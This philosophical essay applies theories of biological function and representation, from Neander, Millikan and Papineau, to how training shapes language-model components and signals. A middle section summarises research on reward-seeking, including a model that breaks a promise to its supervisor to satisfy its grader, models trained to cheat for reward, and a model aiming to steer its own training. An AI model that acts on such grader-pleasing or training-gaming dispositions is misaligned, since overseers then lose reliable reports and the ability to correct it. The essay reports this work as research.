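The selected-effects theory is about why existing things are still there, which is a reason to give the later part of training more importance. The weight on confidence ends at 1 rather than 0.5 because of the 10 wrong answers. The weight on correctness ends at zero, so the finished program no longer uses correctness. If the engineers had stopped at step 100, the weight on correctness would still have been 0.31. It would have been there because it was useful earlier, even though training was already reducing it. Similarly, a penguin's flippers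 evolved from wings used for flight but are no longer for flying.

Even the final weights don't separate some properties. Correctness varied, since 10 of the 100 answers were wrong, but all 100 were confident, so confidence coincided with anything else true of every answer, such as being in English. If the program had a third input for English, also starting at zero, confidence and English would each end with a weight of 0.5. Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models need enormous amounts of text from many contexts for a similar reason. Varying the context shows which words make a difference to what comes next, much as an experimenter learns which conditions matter by varying one at a time.

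### Running the history again

Engineers can retrain a network from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, and change just one thing, whereas nobody can repeat the evolution of frogs with flies of a different colour. Engineers can also record which examples were responsible for each update.

Suppose the engineers in the two-weight example remove the input for confidence and train again. The weight on correctness rises to 1, but the average loss cannot fall below 0.05 because the 10 wrong answers still score zero. If the engineers remove the input for correctness instead, the loss falls to zero, so confidence could reduce the loss further than correctness could. When the two properties always coincide, removing either input makes no difference to the final loss, because the weight on the other rises to 1. A feature may therefore have helped throughout the original training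 even if a rerun without it reaches the same loss.

The engineers could also change the rewards and retrain the program. If the raters reject the 10 wrong answers, giving them a target of 0, the weights settle at 1 for correctness and 0 for confidence. This shows that the program had relied on confidence because the raters rewarded confident wrong answers.

A log of the updates gives more detail without a rerun. In the first update, the correct answers contributed 0.9 of the total push of 1.0 on the confidence weight. By step 20, the correct answers were pushing the weight down by about 0.007, and the wrong answers were pushing it up by about 0.044. For a model with billions of weights, such a log would be enormous, and connecting changes in the weights to recognisable features would take further research. Reruns of the largest models are also expensive, so the clearest experiments use small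 ones.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, with a reward that depended only on whether its answer was correct. In most runs, each prompt mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. The suggestion was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and one set of runs had no suggestions. They trained three models in each condition on the same arithmetic problems, so only the suggestions differed between conditions.

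They then tested the models on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. The models whose training suggestions had been right at least half the time followed almost all of the wrong suggestions. By the end of training, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the answers of models trained with no suggestions or with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time.

Soubki and colleagues call following suggestions a "hitchhiker" trait because the reward function does not explicitly target it. But by Sober's test, training probably did select for it, because following suggestions led to correct answers, which earned the reward. The example question has four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and a model that is bad at arithmetic would do better by following a suggestion that is right half the time. The habit did not develop when suggestions were no better than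 chance. So training can select for a property that is not part of the scoring rule, just as natural selection favoured pumping without any rule about hearts.

The same paper simulates a genuine free rider. The simulation has 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. A hidden quality determines how likely an answer is to earn a reward, and the researchers attach a trait that correlates with quality but has no effect on the reward. Like the green of the small balls, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive, and it became rarer when the correlation was negative.

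To measure such changes, Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average score for a trait across the model's answers, and s is the score of a particular answer. ω is that answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The second term covers changes in the answers' scores. It is zero for a trait such as confidence, because a given answer is worded just as confidently after the update.

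Suppose the question-answering model gives a confident "Canberra" with probability 0.3, a hedged "Canberra" with 0.3 and a confident "Sydney" with 0.4. An update changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The share of confident answers rises from 0.7 to 0.8 and the share of correct answers rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so the covariance is 0.1 for both traits. The equation correctly accounts for both increases, but it cannot show whether the raters rewarded correctness, confidence or both. It measures selection of a trait, and a further experiment is needed to find out whether there was selection for it.

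Soubki and colleagues use the long tails of male long-tailed widowbirds, whose tail feathers are about half a metre long, as an example of a trait that is correlated with fitness but does not cause it. Yet they also describe a 1982 experiment in which Malte Andersson lengthened some males' tails by gluing on feathers and found that these males mated more successfully. If mating success leads to more offspring, this is evidence of selection for long tails, because Andersson changed only the tail, as Sober's test requires.

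Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 patterns of activity inside a second language model as it trained on arithmetic word problems. Patterns that had correlated with reward at the start generally became stronger, and those that had correlated negatively with it generally became weaker. But the researchers had frozen the weights of the layers that produced these patterns, to keep the measurements comparable, so the patterns changed because the model wrote different answers. A pattern can therefore become more active during training even if training has done nothing to keep or strengthen the component that produces it.

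### What behaviour on new cases reveals

Researchers often test a trained model on inputs that have one of two properties but not the other. For example, one game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Testing it on a level with the coin somewhere else can show what the agent is now disposed to do, but not, by itself, which disposition training selected for, because present behaviour also depends on where training started.

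In the two-weight example, suppose correctness and confidence always coincide in training. If the weight on correctness starts at 0.4 and the weight on confidence at zero, the trained program gives a correct but hedged answer a score of 0.7. If the starting weights are swapped, it gives the same answer 0.3. Both programs had the same data and rewards, so they differ only because of their starting weights. Someone could also set the weights by hand to 0 for correctness and 1 for confidence. That program would favour confidence in every new case, with no history of selection.

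In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested for reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that merely has habits that earn high scores is not a reward-seeker in this sense. Reward-seeking is especially hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves like a model that does what its designers want as long as the grader rewards what the designers want.

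The researchers separated these dispositions by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on its own set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the developers or users preferred another. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. About 4,600 documents described each authority's preference, but they didn't describe how AI models responded, so that the model could not imitate an example. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks.

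The measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, other prefers not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, other prefers f)

Here f is a coding style, R is how often a copy uses it, and logit R is ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive Δ means that the model follows the grader's preference. The researchers needed opposing preferences because an earlier version of the method, which presented one authority's preference at a time, had failed. In that version, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership would want to comply and adopted the style. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each of three models had been trained to please.

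Højmark and colleagues applied the method to saved copies from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. One test made the model choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks and the leadership valued honesty. It broke the promise 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 in the early copy to about 4.2 in the late one.

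The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations over the run. Preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, against each other. In a separate test, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward increased the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

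This is good evidence of what the late o3 copy was disposed to do on these tasks. The comparison between stages also shows that the disposition grew during training, which testing only the finished model could not have shown. But a disposition can grow even if it isn't what earned the rewards. The late copy might have become more sensitive to graders because it became more capable in general, and so better at understanding what graders are. To test this, researchers could repeat part of the run while blocking the model's use of information about the grader, and see whether the rewards fell.

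Højmark and colleagues mention a result of roughly this kind from Anthropic's work on its model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found internal activity that tracked how easily the model could cheat in an environment. Both this activity and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders grew over training. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore helping to earn reward, which it would have to do for training to select for it. This is stronger evidence about function than the promise test, although it concerns a different model.

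Reinforcement learning does not always make a model seek reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the study during a training course. The replication used Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not find the effect. This was a small project on one model, but it is a reason to examine each training run separately.

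### When training favours reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning may favour reward-seeking over ordinary habits that earn the same scores because reward-seeking is useful in more places. Suppose a model trains on ten kinds of task, with 100 updates for each. A habit that helps with only one kind can be strengthened by 100 updates. Working out what the grader wants may help with all ten, so all 1,000 updates can strengthen it, provided that what the model learns on one kind of task carries over to the others.

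*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still come to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough. The less likely it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be. On a log-log plot of initial likelihood against task variety, the boundary between the cases where reward-seeking comes to dominate and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

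In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues study the more general question of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes. Arguments about how traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and they present their measurements as a shared way to compare and test those arguments.

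An account of training pressures has an advantage over a behavioural test for deciding a trait's function, because it can explain how the trait spread through its effects and suggest what to change in a rerun. To test whether varied training selects for reward-seeking as a general strategy, researchers could train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on varied tasks and one on similar tasks, and compare how much reward-seeking develops. If it developed only in the copy trained on varied tasks, that would support the claim. But variety should also favour other general strategies, such as reading instructions carefully, so the experiment would also need to check that thinking about the grader was what raised the scores.

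After such an experiment, the favoured trait would still fit several descriptions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking has no special place in a family of motivations that training could favour equally. For instance, one model might aim for high scores, and another might aim to have training strengthen its current tendencies, using high scores as the means. Both would give the same answers during training and receive the same updates. Because high scores lead to the strengthening, Sober's test would favour the strengthening whichever aim the model had.

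## Choosing the most immediate description

Sober's test cannot show which effect in a chain is the function, since it always selects the last one. Karen Neander's 1995 paper *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* looks at failures instead. When an organism cannot do something, biologists attribute the failure to some of its parts and not others. Neander argued that this practice singles out one effect in the chain for each part, the most immediate one.

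### Finding the part at fault

In *Is Representation Rife?*, the philosopher David Papineau explains Neander's reasoning with the case of someone whose muscles are short of oxygen. Supplying the muscles with oxygen is one of the lungs' functions, so the lungs have failed to perform a function. But they may be healthy, and loading the blood with oxygen while a weak heart fails to circulate it. Because the heart and lungs supply the muscles together, a shortage there doesn't show which of them is malfunctioning. If blood comes out of the lungs without oxygen, however, the lungs are malfunctioning.

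Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, recount one of Neander's own examples, in which a female mammal cannot conceive because her fallopian tubes are blocked. Her ovaries are partly for bringing about pregnancy, and they are not doing so, yet biologists would not say they are malfunctioning.

Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish version of an article from 1998, sets out the general argument. It has four steps:

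1. When everything works, a trait has a whole chain of effects, and selection favoured the trait for all of them.
2. The trait has each later effect by having an earlier one.
3. The later effects also need other parts to work, so when one of them is missing, another part may be at fault.
4. One effect depends on this trait alone, so its absence shows that this trait is malfunctioning. That effect is the trait's specific function.

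The fourth step needs a rule for where to stop, because lungs oxygenate the blood by creating pressure differences in their air sacs, which could be called the more immediate effect. Neander's rule borrows from Cummins, who explained complex systems by dividing them into parts and then dividing the parts. An organism divides into a circulatory system, a respiratory system and so on, and the circulatory system divides into the heart, the vessels and the blood. A part's specific function is its immediate effect at the lowest level where the analysis still treats it as undivided. For the lungs, that effect is oxygenating the blood, since the pressure differences appear only after the analysis has divided the lungs into smaller parts.

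Taken literally, the fourth step is too strict. Healthy lungs cannot oxygenate blood in a room without oxygen, so even their most immediate effect depends on something besides the lungs. The natural fix is to include the input in the function, so that lungs are for oxygenating blood when they receive air that contains oxygen. The same fix is necessary for neural networks, because most parts get their inputs from other parts that may be faulty.

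Neander counted every effect in the chain as a function, and gave the specific function priority only when asking whether a part is malfunctioning. Fagerberg and Garson find this needlessly complicated. They hold that only the most immediate effect is a function, and that the rest are benefits that normally follow from it. They argue that if keeping the animal alive were a function of the heart, it would also be a function of the liver and the lungs. This resembles the case against treating lowering the loss as a component's function. They also consider a car that has stopped. If every part of the engine had the function of making the car go, every part would now be failing, which would not help a mechanic decide which one to replace.

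But a selected-effects function should explain why a thing is there, and the stricter view leaves out part of that explanation. Insulin secretion alone doesn't explain why animals have a pancreas. The explanation also has to mention that insulin controls blood sugar and that too much blood sugar is harmful. Neander's milder version is preferable because it keeps these later effects as functions and uses the most immediate effect to decide whether an organ is malfunctioning.

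### What the rule gives for a language model

Most large language models are transformers, networks with many layers. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers for every token in the text, and later layers read these lists. Within a layer, components called attention heads move information from one token's list to another's.

Suppose that one head in the question-answering model copies information from "Australia" to the end of the question, where the answer will begin. Later layers use this information to find "Canberra". If damage to one of those layers makes the model answer "Sydney", the head has not malfunctioned, because it still copied the right information. Its specific function is to copy information about the named country to the end of the question. Naming the right capital is a later effect that also depends on several other parts of the model.

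Engineers can check such a claim by recording the head's output in a working copy of the model, inserting it at the same point in the faulty copy, and seeing whether that copy then gives the right answer. If it does, the fault lies in the head or in something that feeds it, and comparing the head's inputs in the two copies will show which.

The familiar-name feature is less straightforward. By itself, it signals to later layers that the name is common, which is a more immediate description of what it is for than producing flat answers. Later layers determine whether its activity leads to a flat answer, so if it doesn't, the fault could lie in those layers.

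Papineau uses the specific function more loosely, in a theory of what desires are for. A hungry person's desire for food might make their arm move, which brings food to the mouth and then the stomach, and digestion, health, survival and offspring may follow. The arm movement comes first, but it depends on the person's beliefs as much as on the desire. Someone who believed the food was in a cupboard across the room would walk there instead. Papineau therefore picks the first result that the desire should produce whatever the person believes, which is food in the stomach.

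This goes beyond Neander's rule. A person with a false belief about what is in the cupboard stays hungry even though the desire hasn't malfunctioned, so by the test of blame, food in the stomach isn't specific to the desire either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers dispute whether Papineau's proposal fully settles what a desire is for.

Some parts of a model may resemble desires in this way. Suppose a feature makes the model hedge in any language, favouring "I think" in English and "je crois" in French. The choice of words depends on other features, which track the language. On Papineau's version, the hedging feature is for producing a hedge, whereas on Neander's it is for signalling to later layers that a hedge is appropriate. Neander's version is safer for finding faults, because engineers can measure the signal without assuming that the rest of the model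 works.

The output layer has a simpler job. It computes a score z for every token and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

If "Canberra" scores 2, "Sydney" scores 1 and "Possibly" scores 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, ignoring all other tokens. If the earlier layers had output numbers that favoured "Sydney", the output layer would have been working properly when it gave "Sydney" the highest probability. Engineers wrote the formula that turns scores into probabilities, so training shaped only the weights that compute the scores.

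For the whole model, the larger system is the question-answering service, in which separate software picks a token using the model's probabilities. If the model gives "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05, and the software picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, one answer in twenty will be "Sydney". Engineers could prevent this without changing the model by making the software always pick the most likely token. The model's most immediate effect is therefore a set of probabilities for the next token, and the printed answer also depends on the software.

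An untrained network with random weights also produces a set of probabilities, so the function must be to produce suitable ones. Suppose that 70% of writers continue a certain kind of passage with one token and 30% with another. A model that gives the first token a probability of p, and the second the rest, has an average loss of

−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when p is 0.7, and it rises to about 0.76 when p is 0.9. Yet even the best possible model has a loss of about 1.20 whenever a writer chooses the rarer token. The writer's choice causes that loss without the model malfunctioning. So the specific function of the pretrained model is to give next-token probabilities that match how text of that kind continues, not to have a low loss on each token.

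| Item | Specific function | A later effect that other parts can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | Copying information about the named country to the start of the answer | Naming the right capital |
| Familiar-name feature | Signalling to later layers that a name is common | A flat answer |
| Output layer | Turning the last list of numbers into probabilities | A high probability for the right token |
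| Whole pretrained model | Giving next-token probabilities that match how the text continues | A correct answer on the screen |

These answers differ because they concern different items, so the difference is no objection to the rule. The rule is harder to apply when one item belongs to several systems. Papineau found this problem when applying Neander's rule to the signal that triggers a frog's tongue. As part of the system that catches prey, the signal is about flies. As part of the larger system that fills the stomach, it is about things that fill stomachs, and for digestion it is about nutrients. Papineau suggests either naming the system every time or attributing content only to states in creatures with beliefs and desires.

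The familiar-name feature likewise belongs both to a network that predicts text and to a service that answers questions. Its signal could be about which continuation is likely or about whether the model can be relied on. We can't use the test of blame to decide between these, because the test requires us to have already chosen a system. During pretraining, though, the predictor was the only system there was. The training program scored the network's probabilities directly, no software picked tokens, and nobody read any answers. That is a good reason to treat the feature as part of a predictor, at least until post-training begins.

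### Nearest effects and nearest causes

Neander originally used the rule not only to choose between effects but also to decide what a part responds to. She concluded that the frog's detector is for detecting small dark things, because it detects flies by detecting small dark things. Papineau objects that detecting something is not an effect. The detector's effects are that the tongue shoots out, catches something small and dark, and so brings the frog a fly and a meal. The nearest of these effects is the tongue's movement, which could be described as a response to small dark things or to flies. Choosing the nearest effect does not favour either description. Papineau adds that "detecting" is close to "representing", which is what the theory set out to explain.

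The same gap exists in the model. The familiar-name feature's nearest effect is a signal to later layers, but the feature might send it in response to common names or to subjects the model has information about. A rule about effects does not settle which of these causes the signal.

Neander returned to the question in a 2013 article and in the 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*, using the idea of a response function. The review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* quotes the definition "functions to respond to something by doing something". A system responds to a thing when the thing causes it to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a visual system that enters a certain state when red things cause it to. If selection favoured the system partly for that disposition, the system has the function of entering the state in response to red, and the state represents red. This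 answers part of Papineau's objection, because we can describe the cause and the effect without the word "detect". It also implies that the frog's state does not represent flies as such, since frogs were never sensitive to the difference between flies and other small dark things.

But red things cause the state only by way of reflected light and activity in the retina, and the visual system responds to those too. Neander therefore added a second condition. Let R be the state, C the distant cause and P a nearer one. R represents C and not P if:

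1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to P, this was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to surfaces, and not the other way round, so the state represents the surface. On Neander's later theory, then, a state represents a more distant cause rather than the nearest one, provided that the system was sensitive to the distant cause and responded to the nearer ones as a means of responding to it. We can therefore describe a single part's function by its nearest effect and a fairly distant cause.

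The nearest cause of activity in the familiar-name feature is a pattern of numbers from the layers before it. The feature responds to the name by responding to this pattern, so the second condition selects the name rather than the pattern. The condition does not extend the description to "a subject that the model knows about", because the model's knowledge of Australia doesn't cause the word "Australia" to appear in a question. So when the feature became active for an invented chemist with a very common name, it worked correctly. This conclusion could change if the feature turned out to respond to what the model can recall. Researchers could test this by erasing some of the model's facts about Australia and checking whether the feature became less active.

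Some philosophers think the restriction to causes is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ganson argued in 2021 that Neander's theory cannot account for representations of distance based on visual cues that are only statistically related to distance. This objection is serious for neural networks, which learn from correlations whether or not a cause lies behind them. Neander also offered the theory only for perception, and it could not cover every thought, since tomorrow cannot cause a thought about tomorrow. Applying the theory to a language model treats the prompt as something the model perceives, which is at best an analogy.

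### Whether the two conditions fit together

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Price in 2014 and Artiga in 2015 questioned whether the second condition is consistent with Neander's basic idea. The two at least appear to conflict. The first condition excludes food from what the frog's state represents, because a thing's food value never caused the frog's visual system to respond. But the second condition appeals to means and ends, and the frog responds to small dark things as a means of getting food. If means and ends justify saying that the state represents the object rather than the light, they might also seem to justify saying that it represents food.

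The wording of the second condition prevents this, because it compares only causes that have already met the first condition, and food value has not. Schulte also defends the consistency of Neander's view, but argues that it gives the wrong contents in some imaginary cases and arguably in some real ones, such as smell. Smell could cause trouble because an animal responds to molecules in its nose as a means of responding to the carcass that gave them off. Under the second condition, smell then represents the carcass, although one might think it represents only the odour. Schulte has proposed a modified theory to avoid these results.

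It is similarly unclear whether to describe a language model as responding to words or to what caused them. Suppose someone looks out at the rain and types "It's pouring, so I'd better take my", and the model gives a high probability to "umbrella". The rain caused the words, so in a sense the model responded to the rain through them. But similar words occur in novels, where no rain fell and "umbrella" still comes next. In pretraining, responding to the words lowered the loss whether or not it had rained, so the second condition gives no reason to look beyond the words in this example. Other texts may differ, if the facts they report do more to determine which words come next.

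### Whether the rule ends in arithmetic

A language model produces its probabilities largely by multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, and a computer chip multiplies matrices by switching transistors. If the most immediate effect always determines what a model is for, then the model might be for multiplying matrices, or even for switching transistors, rather than for prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues answered a similar suggestion by arguing that the arithmetic is only the means to predicting tokens. That reply isn't enough here, because Neander's rule often selects the means.

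The selected-effects theory gives a better reason to deny that the model's function is to multiply matrices. A network with random weights, or with any other weights that training could have produced, multiplies matrices just as well as the trained one. Multiplying matrices therefore cannot explain why training kept these weights and not others, so training did not give the model that function. The test of blame gives the same result. If a faulty chip computes 3 times 4 as 13, the model's probabilities may be wrong, but engineers will replace the chip and leave the weights alone, because multiplying correctly is the chip's job.

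Neander's rule about undivided parts is needed to rule out the answer that the model is for multiplying by these particular matrices. The reply about random weights doesn't work here, because training did change those numbers. An analysis of the question-answering service treats the model as one part, next to the software that picks tokens and the screen that displays them. The matrices appear only when the analysis divides the model into layers, where they describe what the layers do. Fagerberg and Garson make a similar point about the heart. It pumps because its chambers and valves do various things, but the heart itself doesn't pump by doing something else.

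The choice of item determines the level of description, which is the level where that item appears whole. The choice of item is more open to criticism. A heart has visible edges, but researchers can divide the same network into layers, attention heads or patterns of activity that spread across both. They could even pick out every tenth weight and ask what that collection is for.

A reasonable requirement is that removing an item takes away some recognisable ability and leaves most others intact. The head that copies country names might pass. The set of every tenth weight would almost certainly fail, because removing it would make the model worse at nearly everything. Some cases will be borderline. If a section of a network has no separable parts, Neander's rule can still give an answer for the whole model, but not for anything inside that section.

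### Fluent falsehoods and room for error

If a pretrained model's function is to match how text continues, it can produce falsehoods while working perfectly. Suppose that in a certain kind of forum post, 60% of writers who name Australia's capital write "Sydney". A model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 in such posts has done its job. A theory of function should allow for failure, but this one seems not to count falsehoods, the failure users care about most.

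Neander's view of the frog faces a similar complaint, since a frog that snaps at a pellet is right that something small, dark and moving is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that error is still possible, because frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs. A pretrained model can also fail, for example by giving "Sydney" a probability of 0.6 in encyclopedia-style text, where hardly any writer makes that mistake. It may also lose track of who is speaking in a long dialogue and give the next line to the wrong character.

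On this view, a pretrained model does not malfunction when it repeats a popular falsehood. This is a drawback for anyone who wants a model's function to explain why its false answers are mistakes. But distinguishing a malfunction from an unwanted result is useful to designers, who might otherwise waste time looking for a broken component when the remedy is different text or further training.

Rosas raises another worry about Neander's rule in *Bio-semantics, Ecology and Content Ascription*. Under the rule, researchers experiment on a detector to find out what it responds to. If experiments can settle that, the history of selection seems unnecessary. For a network, at least, the history is still useful. Experiments might show that the familiar-name feature responds to common names and also to strings of capital letters, but they would not show whether the response to capitals is part of its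 function or a side effect that training never corrected. To tell which it is, researchers need to know which response lowered the loss and so helped to keep the feature.

Rosas would use effects that survive most changes in the environment to guide research, and use experiments to identify the mechanisms. Every animal has to feed, and feeding well would still help it reproduce after almost any change in its surroundings. Particular ways of finding food are much less reliable, because they could become useless if the prey came to look different.

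Giving the actual next token a higher probability is the pretrained model's counterpart to feeding, because it always lowers the loss on that token, whatever the text is about. Signalling common names lowers the loss only as long as writers discuss familiar subjects without hedging. The most secure description of the whole model is therefore very close to the most immediate one. Philosophers still disagree about frogs partly because the frog's secure description is about food, while its immediate one is about small dark things. The close agreement between the model's two descriptions strongly supports saying that a pretrained model is for giving next-token probabilities.

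### When the nearest description leaves a tie

The most immediate description can also be too indefinite, even for simple computing devices. Suppose a circuit has two inputs and one output, each of which can carry a low (1–2 volts), medium (3–4 volts) or high (5–6 volts) voltage. Two low inputs produce a low output, two high inputs produce a high output, and every other combination produces a medium output. If only high voltages count as "on", the output is on only when both inputs are on, so the circuit computes AND. If medium voltages also count as "on", the output is on when at least one input is on, so the circuit computes OR. The voltages are the same either way, so the circuit's most immediate effects don't determine which of the two it computes.

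One way to handle such cases is to start with the nearest inputs and outputs, and consider more distant ones only if the nearest fit more than one description equally well. Suppose a sea creature has a circuit like this between two light sensors and its swimming muscles. It drifts when both sensors are dark, swims upwards when both receive bright light, and swims sideways otherwise. If selection favoured the circuit because swimming upwards in bright light brought the creature to food near the surface, the circuit computes AND. If selection favoured it because moving at any sign of light took the creature away from competitors, it computes OR. This approach shares Neander's preference for near descriptions but uses distant effects to break ties.

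The familiar-name feature can leave a tie as well. Suppose its activity ranges from 0 to 1, and a moderately common name produces 0.5. Nothing in the feature itself determines whether 0.5 signals a common name. That depends on the level of activity at which the later layers start to favour flat answers over hedged ones. If that level is 0.3, then 0.5 signals a common name, but if it is 0.8, it doesn't. To say what the feature signals, we therefore have to look one step further along the chain, at the parts of the model that use the signal.

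## Choosing a description further out in the world

A frog would starve if its tongue brought in only small dark things with no food value. Neander describes the frog's detector as a detector of small dark things, which therefore leaves out the reason frogs still have it. Ruth Millikan builds her theory of representation around that reason. A signal inside an animal is useful only because some other part of the animal acts on it. On her view, the signal's content, meaning what would make it correct or mistaken, depends on what has to be true for that other part to succeed. As Bergman explains, the cues that set off the signal make no difference to this success. The tongue feeds the frog if there is food in front of it, however the eye detected the food.

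Millikan's theory also has a simple way to exclude causes that are too near. Neander needed an extra condition to stop a visual state from representing the light that reaches the eye. Millikan can point out that light and retinal images don't feed frogs, so the tongue's success never depended on those alone.

### Producers and consumers

For Millikan, every representation passes from a producer, which makes it, to at least one consumer, which uses it. The frog's visual system is a producer, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is its consumer. The two can also be separate animals. A beaver slaps the water with its tail when there is danger, and other beavers dive for cover.

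Millikan requires that natural selection or learning has fitted producer and consumer to each other. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) describes how this happens in language. Speakers keep using a form of words because hearers often react to it as the speakers want, and hearers keep reacting that way because they often benefit.

She calls a condition "Normal", with a capital N, if it helps explain how the consumer succeeded on the past occasions that account for its survival. Such occasions may be rare. Most blinks keep nothing out of the eye, but the few that do are the reason animals have the reflex. Her rule for finding a signal's content amounts to a procedure:

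1. Find the consumer, which responds to the signal and which selection or learning fitted to the producer.
2. Find the effect of its response that helped to preserve consumers of that kind.
3. Find what had to be true, on those past occasions, for the response to have that effect.
4. If that condition varies with the signal, it is the signal's content.

In the frog, the tongue mechanism is the consumer of the signal, and its response helped earlier frogs by feeding them. This worked only when there was food where the tongue went, so the signal represents food at a certain place and time.

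Withrington's *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* illustrates the rule with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run up into the trees. This protects them from leopards but exposes them to eagles, so running up helps only if the predator is on the ground. The honeybee's dance shows why the fourth step refers to variation. The length and direction of the dancer's run vary with the distance and direction of nectar, and the other bees find the nectar only if the run matches its location.

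Neander found it strange that, on this theory, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error although no part of it has malfunctioned. She accepted that people often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but attributed this to learning and inference, where a sound method can lead to a false conclusion. A frog's response to small dark things is probably innate. Her complaint has less force against a trained model, which learned its responses. The theory even has an advantage for someone judging a confident wrong answer, because it allows the answer to be a mistake without any malfunction. This requires that something in the model represent capitals and not only text about them, which depends on which consumer we choose.

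### Who uses a network's signals

*Teleosemantics* covers theories, including Millikan's and Neander's, that derive content from function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that these theories explain content within a system already organised to use its internal states, but don't explain how such a system arises. While a network's weights are random, its later layers do nothing useful with earlier layers' results, so there is no consumer yet. By the end of training there are several candidates for the consumer, and they use different things.

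In pretraining, the later layers responded to the familiar-name feature's activity by favouring flat continuations, which lowered the loss when the text did continue flatly. By Millikan's procedure, the activity therefore represents that a flat continuation comes next. On Neander's theory, it represents only that a common name is present. If a writer mentions a famous city and then hedges, the activity is a misrepresentation by Millikan's procedure but accurate on Neander's theory.

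Goldstein and Levinstein describe signals of this kind in models that play the board game Othello. As these models learn to predict moves, they form internal representations of the board that help them predict the next one. If later layers use such a representation to find legal moves, they succeed only when it has the pieces in the right places, so it represents the position on the board. The position is more than a list of common word pairs, although the moves already in the text fully determine it.

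The software that uses the model's probabilities to pick a token works well if tokens with high probabilities suit the text so far, so a probability represents how suitable its token is. But engineers wrote this software, and training doesn't alter it. The model does adapt to the software in post-training, since raters score the answers that the software assembled.

A human rater reads whole answers. If the rater's job is to score correct answers high and wrong ones low, the job goes well only when an unhedged answer is true. With the rater as the consumer, "Canberra" represents that Canberra is the capital. But the rater also supplies the feedback that determines which weights training keeps, and in that role is more like the frog's food supply than its tongue. If we instead treat the later layers as the consumer and the rater as part of their surroundings, the layers' success in post-training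 depended on approval, and a signal that leads to an unhedged answer represents that a rater will approve of one. Whether the model's states are about Australia or about raters can therefore depend on whether the rater counts as a consumer or as a condition of another consumer's success.

Replacing the rater with a reward model complicates this further, because the reward model's success depends on whether people would approve of an answer. Correctness matters only to the extent that people approve of correct answers. Engineers sometimes retrain a reward model on answers from newer versions of the language model. The two models then adapt to each other, which is closer to what Millikan requires.

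Finally, the user wants true answers. Users' reactions did not shape this model, though they could shape a later one if the company trains on them.

| Consumer | What it uses | Resulting function | Resulting content | Did producer and consumer adapt to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers, in pretraining | The familiar-name feature's activity | Making flat continuations likely where they fit | A flat continuation comes next | Yes, throughout training |
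| Token-picking software | Probabilities | Getting suitable tokens picked | This token suits the text so far | No, only the model adapted |
| Human rater | An answer | Helping the rater to score accurately | Canberra is the capital | Mostly no, the model adapted to the rater |
| Reward model | An answer | Helping it to match human scores | People would approve of this answer | Partly, if engineers retrain it |
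| User | An answer | Giving the user a true belief | Canberra is the capital | No, unless later training uses the user's reactions |

Only the later layers clearly meet Millikan's requirement. Gradient descent adjusted them together with the layers that feed them, on the same examples and for the same reduction in loss. They are the best choice of consumer for signals inside the network.

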